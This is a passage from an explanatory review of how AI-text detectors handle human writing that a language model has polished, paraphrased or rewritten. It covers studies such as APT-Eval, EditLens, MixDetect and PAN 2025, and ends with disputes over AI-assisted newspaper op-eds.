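| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 27% | 0.77 | 52% |
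| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 28% | 0.65 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 32% | 0.59 | 53% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.41 | 45% | 0.51 | 50% |

Llama 2 7B changed about 41% of the text when asked for extremely minor polishing, and 39% when asked to edit 1% of the words. The high rates for ZeroGPT, Pangram and GPTZero therefore come from texts that the model had substantially reworded.

The first row is better evidence that light polishing causes detectors to flag human writing. Llama 3.1 70B changed about 6% of the text, yet the detectors flagged an average of 27% of the results. They flagged an average of 7% of untouched texts, or 14% if the published rates are half the correct values.

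Saha and Feizi conclude that detectors penalise people who use older or smaller models, perhaps because newer models write more like people. Part of the difference could be that Llama 2 7B changed the text more. But that can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o's major polishing changed the text slightly more than Llama 3 8B's did, and detectors flagged far less of GPT-4o's output.

The similarity filter also makes the models harder to compare. It kept 61% of the versions by Llama 2 7B but 98% of those by GPT-4o, so the two sets don't contain the same texts.

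The detectors also flagged some genres more than others. After extremely minor polishing, they flagged 33% to 56% of speeches, depending on the model, but only 16% to 31% of paper abstracts. With GPT-4o, the share of abstracts flagged fell from 18% after extremely minor polishing to 10% after major polishing. One possible reason for the lower rates is that abstracts are already formal and carefully edited, so a model has less to smooth.

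### A similar test in Arabic

Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, repeated the experiment with 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier. Ten models polished each article at four settings, from 10% to 75%.

The biggest drop was in results from Originality.AI, a commercial detector. It correctly labelled 92% of the untouched human articles as human, but only 12% of those that Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished at the 10% setting. The result varied greatly with the polishing model:

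| Model, at the 10% setting | Jaccard similarity to the original | Articles still labelled human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.89 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 23% |
| Llama 4 17B | 0.65 | 71% |
| Mistral | 0.65 | 12% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.45 | 12% |

Only Claude 4 Sonnet came close to light polishing, and Originality.AI treated its versions almost the same as the originals. If an article keeps the same number of distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.65 means that the model replaced about a fifth of them, and 0.45 means nearly two-fifths. So a 10% edit did not cause the fall from 92% to 12%.

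Texts polished by Llama 4 and Mistral were equally similar to the originals, but Originality.AI gave very different results for them. Its results apparently depended on which words the model chose, as well as how many it changed.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Almohaimeed and colleagues checked 100 of the articles with Originality.AI by hand because they could not automate it. For all ten models, their results at the 10% and 25% settings are identical, even though most of the models changed the text noticeably more at 25%. This is very unlikely to be chance and may be a mistake in recording the results.

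The researchers also asked chat models to act as detectors. GPT-4o still labelled at least 95% of the articles human after polishing at the 10% setting, but this is because it seldom flags any text as machine-written. It recognised only 15.5% of the articles that models had written from scratch.

### What has changed since early 2025?

The detectors in APT-Eval date from early 2025 or earlier, and two of the commercial ones had unusually low thresholds. Saha and Feizi counted a text as machine-written if it scored above 0.01 on Pangram or 0.03 on GPTZero, both on scales from 0 to 1.

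Saha and Feizi set Pangram's threshold so low to get the highest overall accuracy. No untouched human text scored above 0.01, so lowering the threshold to that point caught more machine texts without adding false positives. Judging by the accuracy figure, Pangram still missed a quarter of the machine texts. The low threshold meant that a human text counted as flagged if polishing raised its score from almost zero to just over 0.01.

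In December 2025, Pangram (2025) announced version 3.0, which replaces the choice between human and machine with four labels: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. The company reports that version 3.0 labels about 1 in 700 human essays as lightly assisted and 1 in 15,000 as fully generated.

In one of Pangram's examples, ChatGPT edits a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. The version it produces when asked to "clean this up" scores 0.52 and is labeled "lightly edited". A version with more vibrant language scores 0.79 ("moderately edited"), and one rewritten in Ishiguro's style scores 0.89 ("fully AI").

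The boundaries between labels can still determine whether someone is accused. For free users with the assistance labels switched off, Pangram 3.0 shows lightly assisted text as human and moderately assisted text as AI-generated. The May 2026 version changed the scale so that "human" ends at 0.25 and "AI" starts at 0.75, and a score of 0.52 now counts as moderate assistance. Pangram also says this version produces fewer false positives on non-native English.

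Independent tests of newer Pangram versions have had mixed results. Pangram 3.0 rarely labelled the polished peer reviews in Saha and colleagues' study "AI", but Pangram 3.2 flagged most of the abstracts that Karr and colleagues had Gemini rewrite. Gemini's rewriting probably changed the abstracts more than polishing changed the reviews.

Newer detectors also separate degrees of polishing somewhat better. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested its own detector and EditLens, the method behind Pangram 3.0, on APT-Eval. The rank correlation between the score and the requested degree of polishing was 0.58 for MixDetect and 0.47 for EditLens, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Neither could reach 1, because the polishing models followed their instructions only loosely. MixDetect's average score rose from 0.09 for the lightest polishing to 0.32 for the heaviest. It barely changed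 when one person edited another's writing, a comparison that separates the effect of editing from the effect of a machine.

### Is the detector reacting to fluency or to the machine?

Polishing a text with a model makes it more fluent, as any good editor would, but also introduces words that the model tends to choose. An experiment with human editors can show how much fluency alone affects whether detectors flag a text.

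In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native English writers before and after professional editing. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. Wordvice forbids its editors to rewrite with AI but lets them use AI tools to find grammatical mistakes. About three-quarters of the documents date from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence. In the full dataset, the editors' additions and deletions typically came to about 17.5% of the original text.

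The researchers tested 13 detectors, all with a threshold of 0.5 on a common scale. Here are five of the results for the documents from 2018 to 2022:

| Detector | Flagged before human editing | Flagged after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ (likelihood-based) | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE (trained) | 16.7% | 7.6% |

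Another table in the paper gives somewhat different changes for the same years, such as a rise of 5.4 percentage points for Fast-DetectGPT and a fall of 13.0 for MAGE. The direction of change is the same in both tables for four of the five detectors, and the fifth, Binoculars, barely changes in either.

Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more documents after editing, as you would expect if editing replaces awkward phrases with more predictable ones. MAGE flagged far fewer. It may have learned to treat some features of non-native English as signs of machine text, which would fit the bias against non-native writers that earlier studies found in detectors.

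The size of the change also depended on the amount of editing. MAGE's score fell by an average of 0.03 in the least-edited fifth of documents and 0.21 in the most-edited fifth. But across the 13 detectors, the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes.

We can learn little about fluency from some of the other results. GLTR and three similar detectors flagged more than 99% of the documents both before and after editing. The threshold was clearly wrong for these detectors, and editing could hardly increase the number of documents they flagged.

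Fluency alone can therefore raise a detector's score, but for the detectors with usable thresholds its effect was modest, and sometimes it lowered the score. Park and colleagues can't say how much of AI polishing's effect on scores comes from fluency, because they didn't have a model polish the same documents. They also didn't test any commercial detectors.

There is better evidence that commercial detectors react mainly to wording produced by a language model. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram and GPTZero flagged many of Gemini's rewrites but none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Published abstracts are usually formal and carefully edited, so polished academic English alone did not trigger the detectors.

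The differences between academic fields support the same conclusion. Pangram flagged 27% of the original theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but only 2% of the chemistry abstracts. Increased use of AI in theology seems a likelier explanation than the field's ordinary style, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from the earlier period. Style remains a possible cause, since Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, and the study has no record of who used AI.

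Measurements of style also suggest that a model leaves more specific traces than general fluency. At a threshold that flagged 5% of human texts, EditLens caught 91% of the edited texts in Shan and colleagues' data. Their 14 simple features were much less effective at separating those texts from human writing.

Researchers could measure the two effects directly by giving the same drafts to human editors and to a model, matching the amount of change, and comparing the detector scores. If both kinds of editing raised the scores equally, the cause would be fluency. Any extra rise after the model's editing would come from the model's word choices.

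### Paraphrasing the human texts too

In most tests of paraphrasing, researchers use a program to paraphrase the machine texts, then compare them with unaltered human texts. But people also use models to reword their own writing, so Shill and Nandi paraphrased both the machine texts and the human texts.

They took 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from RAID, a large collection for testing detectors, and compared the versions before and after DIPPER paraphrased them. They calculated AUROC for paraphrased machine texts against untouched human texts (one-sided) and against paraphrased human texts (two-sided). For the detection rates, they set each threshold to flag 1% of untouched human texts.

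| Detector | AUROC, nothing paraphrased | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC | Machine texts caught, before and after | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74%, 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 69%, 59% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 58%, 53% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 38%, 26% | 7% |
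| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23%, 19% | 7% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 24%, 21% | 3% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 41%, 18% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 21%, 6% | 0% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 23%, 7% | 0% |

In the one-sided comparison, paraphrasing seemed to make the machine texts easier to detect for five of the nine detectors, as measured by AUROC, although three of those five are versions of Fast-DetectGPT. Yet all nine caught fewer machine texts at a strict, fixed threshold. This can happen because paraphrasing brought the machine texts' scores closer together. Fewer scored below typical human texts, which raised AUROC, but fewer also scored above the threshold.

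The gains disappear when both the human and machine texts are paraphrased, and all nine AUROCs are lower than before any paraphrasing. DIPPER also made the human texts look more machine-written to the five detectors that had seemed to improve, but the one-sided test didn't show this because it paraphrased only the machine texts.

The last column matters most for honest writers. Binoculars flagged 1% of the untouched human texts but 14% of the same kind of texts after paraphrasing, and the GPT-Neo version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. A threshold that flags few honest writers when they work unaided can therefore flag many more where people often use a model to reword their drafts.

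The two-sided figures don't fall to 0.5, though. Binoculars still gives a paraphrased machine text a higher score than a paraphrased human text 81% of the time. The original author still affects the score after the same program has reworded both texts, perhaps through the specific details in them.

### How can detectors both miss and over-flag the same kind of text?

Some studies report that detectors miss most human text that a model has reworded, while others report that detectors flag far too much of it. Both findings can be true of the same detector. Suppose a detector gives these invented scores to four sets of 100 texts.

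| Score | Untouched human | Lightly polished human | Thoroughly rewritten human | Written by a model from a topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 70 |
| 60 | 6 | 32 | 45 | 25 |
| 20 | 93 | 65 | 35 | 5 |

One research group sets the detector's threshold at 80, so that it flags 1% of untouched human texts. The group counts a flag on a thorough rewrite as a success. The detector flags 20 of the 100 thorough rewrites, and the group reports that it misses 80% of rewritten text.

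A second group wants the highest accuracy on untouched human texts and texts AI wrote from a topic. It chooses a threshold of 50, which gives 94% accuracy, over 80, which gives 84.5%. It then tests the lightly polished texts and counts each flag as an error. The detector flags 35 of them, so the group reports a false-positive rate of 35%, five times the 7% for untouched texts.

The two groups used the same detector but made three different choices:

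- **Threshold.** If the second group had used the first group's threshold, it would have found only 3 false positives instead of 35.
- **Amount of change.** If the second group had tested the thorough rewrites at its own threshold, the detector would have flagged 65 instead of 35.
- **Label.** If the second group had counted polished text as machine text, its 35 false positives would have become 35 successes, and it would have reported that the detector missed 65% of polished text.

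The real studies differ in the same ways. Perrone and Romano used a 1% false-positive rate and tested heavy rewrites. They counted flags as successes, so the two best detectors' flag rates of 15% to 31% look like a failure to catch machine wording. Saha and Feizi chose thresholds for accuracy, included much lighter edits and counted flags as errors.

Studies sometimes get similar results but disagree about whether rewritten human text counts as human or machine text. With its threshold set at 1% false positives, Binoculars flagged 15% of the rewritten human texts in ARB and 14% of the paraphrased human texts in Shill and Nandi's test. The texts and the rewriting programs were different, so the match is partly luck. Perrone and Romano treat the 15% as a low detection rate, while Shill and Nandi treat the 14% as a high rate of false accusations.

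Pangram flagged 64.4% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and Karr and colleagues interpret this result in two ways. In one table, they present the 64.4% as the false-positive risk for writers who use AI assistance. In another, they present the remaining 35.6% as the share of AI text that Pangram missed.

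## Can detectors be built to recognise rewritten text?

The likelihood-based detectors that miss rewritten human text use ordinary language models, not trained to recognise a model's rewording. An obvious remedy is to train them on examples of it. Wang, Wu and colleagues test this fairly cleanly in *Multi-level Style Preference Optimization*, because their detector, MSPO, keeps Fast-DetectGPT's formula but changes the language model that supplies the probabilities. They trained GPT-Neo, a small open model, on 1,000 pairs of texts, each containing a human text and GPT-3.5's polished version of it, so that it would favour the polished version.

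| Machine text, compared with human text | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT | AUROC, MSPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific abstracts, generated | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Scientific abstracts, polished | 0.36 to 0.45 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Scientific abstracts, half the sentences rewritten | 0.31 to 0.35 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| News, polished | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Reversing Fast-DetectGPT's scores on the polished news would raise its AUROC from 0.27 to 0.73, but the reversed detector would rate nearly all generated text as human. Training moved the scores of polished text to the same side of human text as those of generated text, so one threshold can catch both.

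The polished abstracts make MSPO look better than it is, because they came from GPT-3.5, which also produced the training pairs. The news text came from four other models. Wang and colleagues don't report how much MSPO would catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

### EditLens: estimating how much a model changed

A high MSPO score means that a text resembles polished text, but it doesn't indicate how much the model changed. EditLens estimates the amount of change, which was also the aim of the Polish Ratio in 2023. Thai and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They built it in five steps:

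1. Collect human reviews, Reddit stories, educational web pages and news articles from before the spread of chatbots in 2022.
2. Have three commercial models edit them, using the collection of 303 instructions, and write a synthetic mirror of each text as an example of full generation.
3. Measure how far each edited text is from its source, by embedding distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) or by soft n-grams.
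4. Convert the distance into a target score between 0 and 1.
5. Train a language model to predict the target from the edited text alone.

In step 4, an embedding distance of 0.03 or less counts as 0, because Thai and colleagues judged such edits too small to affect authorship. A distance of 0.15 or more counts as 1. Between the two, the target is

(distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

so a distance of 0.09 gives a target of 0.5.

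They chose the upper limit because it best separated the synthetic mirrors from the heaviest edits. Any rewrite beyond that limit gets the same target as a text the model wrote from a title, even if every fact in it came from a person. EditLens is therefore not designed to tell the most thorough rewrites from text a model generated directly. This may be why, in Shan and colleagues' tests, it was much less accurate at that task than at telling human text from edited text.

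The best version of EditLens uses Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. It divides the scale into four bands, estimates the probability that the text belongs in each, and averages the bands' values, weighted by those probabilities. If the bands count as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, the score is 0.63.

The same average score can mean different things. A text with a 50% probability in each of the two middle bands scores 0.5, which is a reasonable estimate of moderate editing. A text with 50% in the lowest band and 50% in the highest also scores 0.5, but here the score reflects uncertainty about whether a person or a machine wrote the whole text. The difference matters to anyone using the score to judge a student.

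The targets agree only moderately with human judgement. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.67 for the raw distances. When Thai and colleagues sorted the distances into four bands, as the best detector does, alpha fell to 0.50 for embedding distance and 0.48 for soft n-grams.

### How accurate is it?

The main test used new editing instructions but the same models and genres as the training data.

| Detector | Accuracy, human against edited or generated | Accuracy, three classes | F1 score for the edited class |
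| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EditLens | 94.0% | 90.2% | 0.87 |
| Pangram (before version 3.0) | 80.7% | 73.0% | 0.43 |
| GPTZero | not tested | 74.7% | 0.51 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69.1% | 60.6% | 0.61 |
| Binoculars | 68.6% | 48.5% | 0.37 |

Binoculars' accuracy and F1 score in the first test are exactly what you'd get by flagging every text. They imply that about 69% of the test texts were edited or generated and the rest were human. The baseline for the first column is therefore 69%, and neither of the open detectors really beats it.

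Given those shares, EditLens's accuracy of 94.0% and F1 score of 0.956 imply a false-positive rate somewhere between 4% and 13% on untouched human writing. The range is wide because the published figures are rounded. Even the lowest rate in that range is well above the 1% limit used in other studies. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag less human writing but miss more edits.

EditLens was somewhat less accurate on unfamiliar material. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, fell from 0.904 to 0.850 on texts that Llama 3.3 had generated or edited, and to 0.866 on the Enron emails. Both drops are modest, but Llama 3.3 is from the same period as the training models, and Thai and colleagues don't show how well EditLens works on text from models released a year or two later.

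The scores rise with the amount of editing. On APT-Eval, the collection of polished texts, their correlation with the actual edit distance was 0.80, compared with 0.62 for Pangram and 0.33 for Fast-DetectGPT. When a model edited the same human text five times in a row, the average score rose each time. In a test with the writing assistant Grammarly, the instruction "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest.

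Thai and colleagues also checked whether EditLens responds to any kind of editing. One edit by a model raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average, but lowered the score of a machine text by 0.05. This suggests that it does not, although the score of a machine text that is already close to 1 has little room to rise.

Three of the paper's four authors work for Pangram, which sells a detector based on EditLens. They have released the dataset and the model so that others can check the results, and a few people have. Those checks support EditLens on substantial rewriting but give much less reason to trust it on light polishing. In Shan and colleagues' data, it missed more than half of the most lightly edited texts, and the commercial product, Pangram 3.0, labelled most of the polished peer reviews "Human".

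### Scoring each word

MixDetect, which Bao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, scores each word, whereas EditLens gives one number for a whole text. To make the training labels, they aligned each edited text with its source. A word that the model kept is labelled 0, and a word that it inserted is labelled 1. A substitute is labelled 1 minus its similarity, in context, to the word it replaced. The detector learns to predict from the edited text alone whether each word has changed and, if so, by how much.

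In "The service was slow and the soup came cold", the model has replaced two of the nine words. If each substitute has a similarity of 0.8 to the original word, the sentence has:

- a scope of 2/9, or 0.22, which is the share of words changed
- an intensity of 0.2, which is the average size of those changes
- an overall magnitude of 0.044, which is the scope multiplied by the intensity

Separating scope from intensity helps because very different edits can have the same magnitude. Changing 40 words of a 100-word text at an intensity of 0.25 gives a magnitude of 0.10, and so does inserting ten completely new words.

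MixDetect was fairly good at finding the changed words, scoring a changed word higher than an unchanged one 88.5% of the time. It was much worse at estimating the intensity of a change, with a correlation of only 0.38 between predicted and actual intensity for substitutes. On APT-Eval, stronger requests for polishing increased the scope but hardly affected the intensity.

MixDetect's overall scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.91 with those of EditLens. This is weak evidence that either is right, because Bao and colleagues trained MixDetect on the EditLens data, so the two could easily share errors.

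MixDetect also can't mark a deletion. If a model cuts half of someone's essay and leaves the other half alone, the result has no changed word to label. And a model can change a word without contributing the idea, as when it chose "service" in the diner's complaint about the restaurant.

### Sorting texts into classes

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, object to using a similarity score as a measure of AI involvement. They argue that involvement is a fact about how someone wrote a text, which nobody can read directly from a detector's score. They therefore define four classes by what the model had to do:

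| Class | The model's task |
| --- | --- |
| Human-written | None |
| Low AI involvement | Reword a human text sentence by sentence, keeping the order and all the facts |
| High AI involvement | Reword a human text, with freedom to restructure it |
| Fully AI-generated | Continue from a short human opening |

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each combination of genre and model. Accuracy was about 98% on news and between 97% and 99.7% on five-sentence stories. It was lower on introductions to scientific papers, at 93% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% for GPT-4o, but the researchers had only 204 human introductions. A news classifier trained on one model's texts was still at least 90% accurate on the other's.

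These are impressive figures for four classes, but each class comes from a single type of instruction, with small changes for genre, while real users ask for many kinds of edits. The classes also don't correspond to fixed amounts of change. For GPT-4o, the edit distance that best separated low from high involvement was 0.23 in news and 0.61 in stories. At a distance of 0.4, a news article would usually be in the "high" class and a story in the "low" one.

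The classifiers were less reliable when a second program, DIPPER, had paraphrased some of the texts. For news by GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 98% to 77% when the test included these versions. Adding such versions to the training data brought it back to 95%. Zhao and colleagues keep the original label after paraphrasing, so a human text that GPT-4o reworded and DIPPER then paraphrased still counts as "low AI involvement". This fits their definition, but the text could also reasonably be classified as heavily rewritten, since two programs have changed its wording.

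#### REVEAL: asking for reasons

*Reasoning-Aware AIGC Detection via Alignment and Reinforcement* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVEAL, a detector that writes an explanation before it gives a verdict. The researchers began with 66,979 human documents from before ChatGPT's release. Twelve models polished these documents and wrote new texts from summaries of them, producing about 1.4 million texts in total.

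To get examples of reasoning, they gave OpenAI's o3 model texts with their correct labels and asked it to explain each one. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 24,000 texts with these explanations. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning on 10,000 texts that it labelled correctly only some of the time, rewarding correct answers and consistent reasoning.

REVEAL was 70.7% accurate at classifying text as human, polished or generated. GPT-5 and o3, which had no special training for the task, were 48.3% and 47.5% accurate. With three classes of equal size, guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-5 labelled too many polished texts as fully generated.

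In one example, REVEAL correctly identified a complaint about police abuse as human text polished by a model. It attributed the content to a human based on the specific name "Abuja Police Station" and the urgent tone, and the wording to a model based on the clumsy repetition in "released publicly and released".

The reasons may be weaker than they sound, since a person can easily type "released" twice and a model can easily name a police station. REVEAL also learned to explain from a model that already had the answer, which can teach it to make a label sound convincing. Writing the reasons still helped, as accuracy at telling human from AI text on four outside collections fell from 89.9% to 85.2% without them.

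#### The PAN 2025 competition

The hardest public test so far came from PAN, a long-running series of competitions on authorship. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, describe a contest with six categories:

- fully human-written
- human-written, then machine-polished
- machine-written, then machine-humanised (reworded to seem human)
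- human-initiated, then machine-continued
- deeply mixed, with some parts by a person and some by a machine
- machine-written, then human-edited

Twenty-one detectors took part. The best had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the organisers' best baseline. In the same year's simpler contest, which was to distinguish human text from machine text, the best detector had an average score of 0.99. The two contests used different measures, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. REVEAL, after extra training on PAN's data, was 49% accurate on the six categories.

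The test was difficult partly because its material deliberately differed from the training data. It drew on new student essays, peer reviews and collections missing from the training data, including APT-Eval. The balance of categories also changed, with machine continuations of a human opening making up 4% of the training texts and 16% of the test texts. A low score on PAN therefore reflects unfamiliar genres and proportions as well as the difficulty of telling the categories apart.

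For one part of the test set, Bevendorff and colleagues collected their own emails, reviews and reports, had GPT-4o polish the drafts, and edited the results again for actual use. None of the six categories describes this way of working, though it is probably common.

#### GPTZero's "AI Polished" label

GPTZero has added a label for human writing that a model has improved. Napier, in *Behind the Scenes*, calls it "AI Polished", although some captions on the same page use "Lightly edited by AI". It appears as a tag under the existing "Mixed" result. The company compared its detector with two others on 10,000 edited documents:

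| Detector | "Mixed" | "AI" | "Human" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| Copyleaks | 7% | 79% | 14% |
| Originality | no such label | 93% | 7% |

If these figures hold up, far fewer people who polished their own work would have it labelled as AI-generated, though almost a quarter still would.

The 65% probably overstates performance on everyday edits. GPTZero made its own polished and rewritten texts with two simple prompts, then removed those with a very low or very high edit distance because they were too similar to the human or AI class. The benchmark includes texts from these filtered datasets. GPTZero rejected, for example, a thorough rewrite of a news story about Scottish mountain plants. The rewrite keeps the 20-year study, the three million records and the 2,555 species, so a person clearly supplied the content, but GPTZero judged it too close to AI text to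 count as polished.

Napier doesn't say how often the detector gives the new label to text written without AI. The company expects the label to appear on 4.4% of documents that users submit, but without that false-positive rate, we can't tell how many of those labels will be wrong.

### Rewriting the text again

Another kind of detector uses rewriting as the test. RAIDAR, from 2024, uses a language model to rewrite the suspect text and measures how much the text changes. The idea is that a model changes human writing more than machine writing, which already uses wording the model would produce. Perrone and Romano's data fit this, with average edit distances of 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for machine texts.

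Here is how it might work on a sentence from the ferry passage:

| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Human original | The ferry was forty minutes late on Tuesday so I walked round the harbour and counted boats. |
| First rewrite | On Tuesday, the ferry arrived forty minutes behind schedule, so I took a stroll around the harbour and counted the boats. |
| Second rewrite | On Tuesday, the ferry was forty minutes behind schedule, so I strolled around the harbour and counted the boats. |

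Turning the original into the first rewrite takes 11 word edits, ignoring punctuation and capitals. Dividing by the length of the longer version, 21 words, gives an edit distance of 0.52. Turning the first rewrite into the second takes only four edits, a distance of 0.19. If the detector flags any text that changes by less than 0.35, it passes the passenger's own sentence and flags the rewritten one.

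So RAIDAR should classify thoroughly rewritten human text as machine-written, which is correct for the wording but not for the content. It might even do better here than a likelihood-based detector, which can mistake an unusual name such as *Second Mortgage* for a sign of human wording. RAIDAR's rewriting model copies the name from the text it is given, whoever wrote that text.

Light polishing should have the opposite result. If a model has added only a comma, nearly all the human wording remains for the next rewrite to change, and the text should pass as human. People who already write plain, conventional prose could be falsely accused, because the model would change little of it.

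These are predictions based on how the method works. They could be tested on Perrone and Romano's dataset by having each model rewrite its 1,800 rewritten human texts once more. If the average edit distance were near 0.35, RAIDAR would score these texts like any other machine text. If it stayed near 0.60, RAIDAR would miss most of them.

L2R, a later method, trains the rewriting model to change human text more and machine text less, which widens the gap between the two. Whether it classifies rewritten human text as human or machine would then depend on how the developers label such text in the training data, since the label determines whether the model learns to change it more or less.

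#### Scoring a paraphrase instead of the document

Shill and Nandi tested a method that sounds similar to RAIDAR and got a poor result. They took 100 human and 100 machine documents, made five paraphrases of each, and scored the paraphrases with Fast-DetectGPT instead of the originals. They hoped this would catch machine text that people had altered to avoid detection, since nobody can control what the paraphraser will write.

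| What Fast-DetectGPT scored | Mean score, human | Mean score, machine | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The document | −0.24 | 4.56 | 0.95 |
| Its paraphrases | −1.68 | −0.50 | 0.81 |

The AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.77 on machine documents that a program had paraphrased once. The AUROC of log-likelihood, a simpler detector, fell from 0.86 to 0.63.

The result doesn't count against RAIDAR, because the two procedures use different evidence. RAIDAR compares a document with its rewrite and uses the size of the change as the score. Shill and Nandi discarded the document and scored only the paraphraser's output. In the ferry example, this would mean comparing the first rewrite with the second without seeing the documents they came from. Both rewrites are in the same model's words, so they look much alike, and the difference between 0.52 and 0.19 is lost.

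As in the two-sided test, the paraphrases still carry some information about the original author, but less than the document itself does.

#### Giving the detector a hint of the prompt

*Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCRP, a method in which a small language model generates a title for a document. The model then processes the unaltered document with and without the title, and a classifier uses the differences, such as how much more predictable each word becomes with the title. This is a modest attempt to address the capybara problem, since the title restores a little of the request that the detector never had.

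MCRP had an average AUROC of 0.96 on texts that a model had rewritten, polished or expanded, compared with 0.70 for RADAR, 0.68 for Binoculars and 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT. But Hao and colleagues trained MCRP's classifier on the same kind of texts that they tested it on, and they don't make clear whether the models revised human or machine writing.

That detail matters a great deal here because MCRP assumes that machine text tends to expand a short instruction. A rewrite of somebody's draft doesn't, and a title like "Waiting for the Ferry" doesn't make *Second Mortgage* more predictable. The 0.96 would matter much more if the sources turned out to be human.

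### What can't a detector recover from the final text?

Training on rewritten text helps a detector recognise a model's wording. The evidence is strongest when the model has changed much of the text and the detector has learned from similar models and instructions. More training data could widen the range of cases where this works and would probably reduce errors on new models, but it can't supply information that is missing from the text.

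Thai and colleagues state the limit in mathematical form. If Y is the final text, X its unknown source and Δ the amount of change between them, the best possible prediction is

f(y) = E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y]

The best prediction is the average amount of change over all the ways that exact text could have come about. Take the sentence "The staff was slow, and the soup arrived cold." Suppose half the time a person typed it, so the change is 0, and half the time a model produced it from a rougher draft, with a change of 0.8. The best prediction is then 0.4, which is wrong in both cases. A larger network or a better design would give the same answer.

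Longer texts are easier to classify because there are fewer plausible ways they could have been written. A 500-word essay full of phrases typical of a model is unlikely to be untouched human writing. But some ways of writing produce very similar texts at any length, and it is especially hard to tell whether a person or a model worked on the text first. When professional editors revised machine-written text, the EditLens score fell in 89% of cases, by 0.33 on average. A score of 0.6 might therefore belong to a person's essay edited by a model or a model's essay edited by a person.

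Content origin is even harder to detect. The rewritten ferry passage could have come from the passenger's own paragraph, from a few notes ("Tuesday, ferry 40 min late, 11 boats with names, best *Second Mortgage*"), or from a model that invented the whole trip. REVEAL treats specific details as evidence of a person, which is often reasonable, but a detector cannot check whether a boat called *Second Mortgage* ever existed. The passenger's first draft would show where the content came from, as would the chat in which they asked for the rewrite.

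## Should rewritten text count as human or as machine?

Whether rewritten text should count as human or machine depends on what the label is for. Someone collecting human prose to study its style should leave out a model's rewrites, however personal their content. A university that allows help with language has no reason to punish a student for submitting such a rewrite. In August 2026, disputes over three opinion pieces made the disagreement public.

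### Three opinion pieces

The investor Stanley Druckenmiller wrote a column in *The Wall Street Journal* criticising the US Treasury secretary's interventions in the bond market. Readers suspected he had used AI, and one posted a Pangram result of 100%. NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* quotes him as saying "Of course I used AI" and reports that he compared it to using a calculator for maths. He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

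Nover (2026) reported in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the newspaper found no breach of its policies and added no disclosure. Paul Gigot, who edits the *Journal*'s editorial page, said the question was whether a contributor's piece "reflects an author's original argument".

Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, had written about tariffs in the *Financial Times* earlier that month. Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article* reports that three days after publication, the newspaper added a note about the use of AI to condense a longer draft, a practice its code of conduct prohibits. Hausmann said he had not known about the rule, according to Saunders (2026) in *No One Has Run the AI Studies*.

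Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at Berkeley, argued in *The San Francisco Standard* that some of her students could not do middle-school maths. In The Next Web's *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*, she says AI helped edit the Standard piece and people spent several hundred hours on it, including about 80 hours of her own.

| Writer and outlet | Stated use of AI | Pangram result | Outlet's rule for the writer |
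| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Druckenmiller, *Wall Street Journal* | Writing, to an unclear extent | 100% | The argument must be the author's own |
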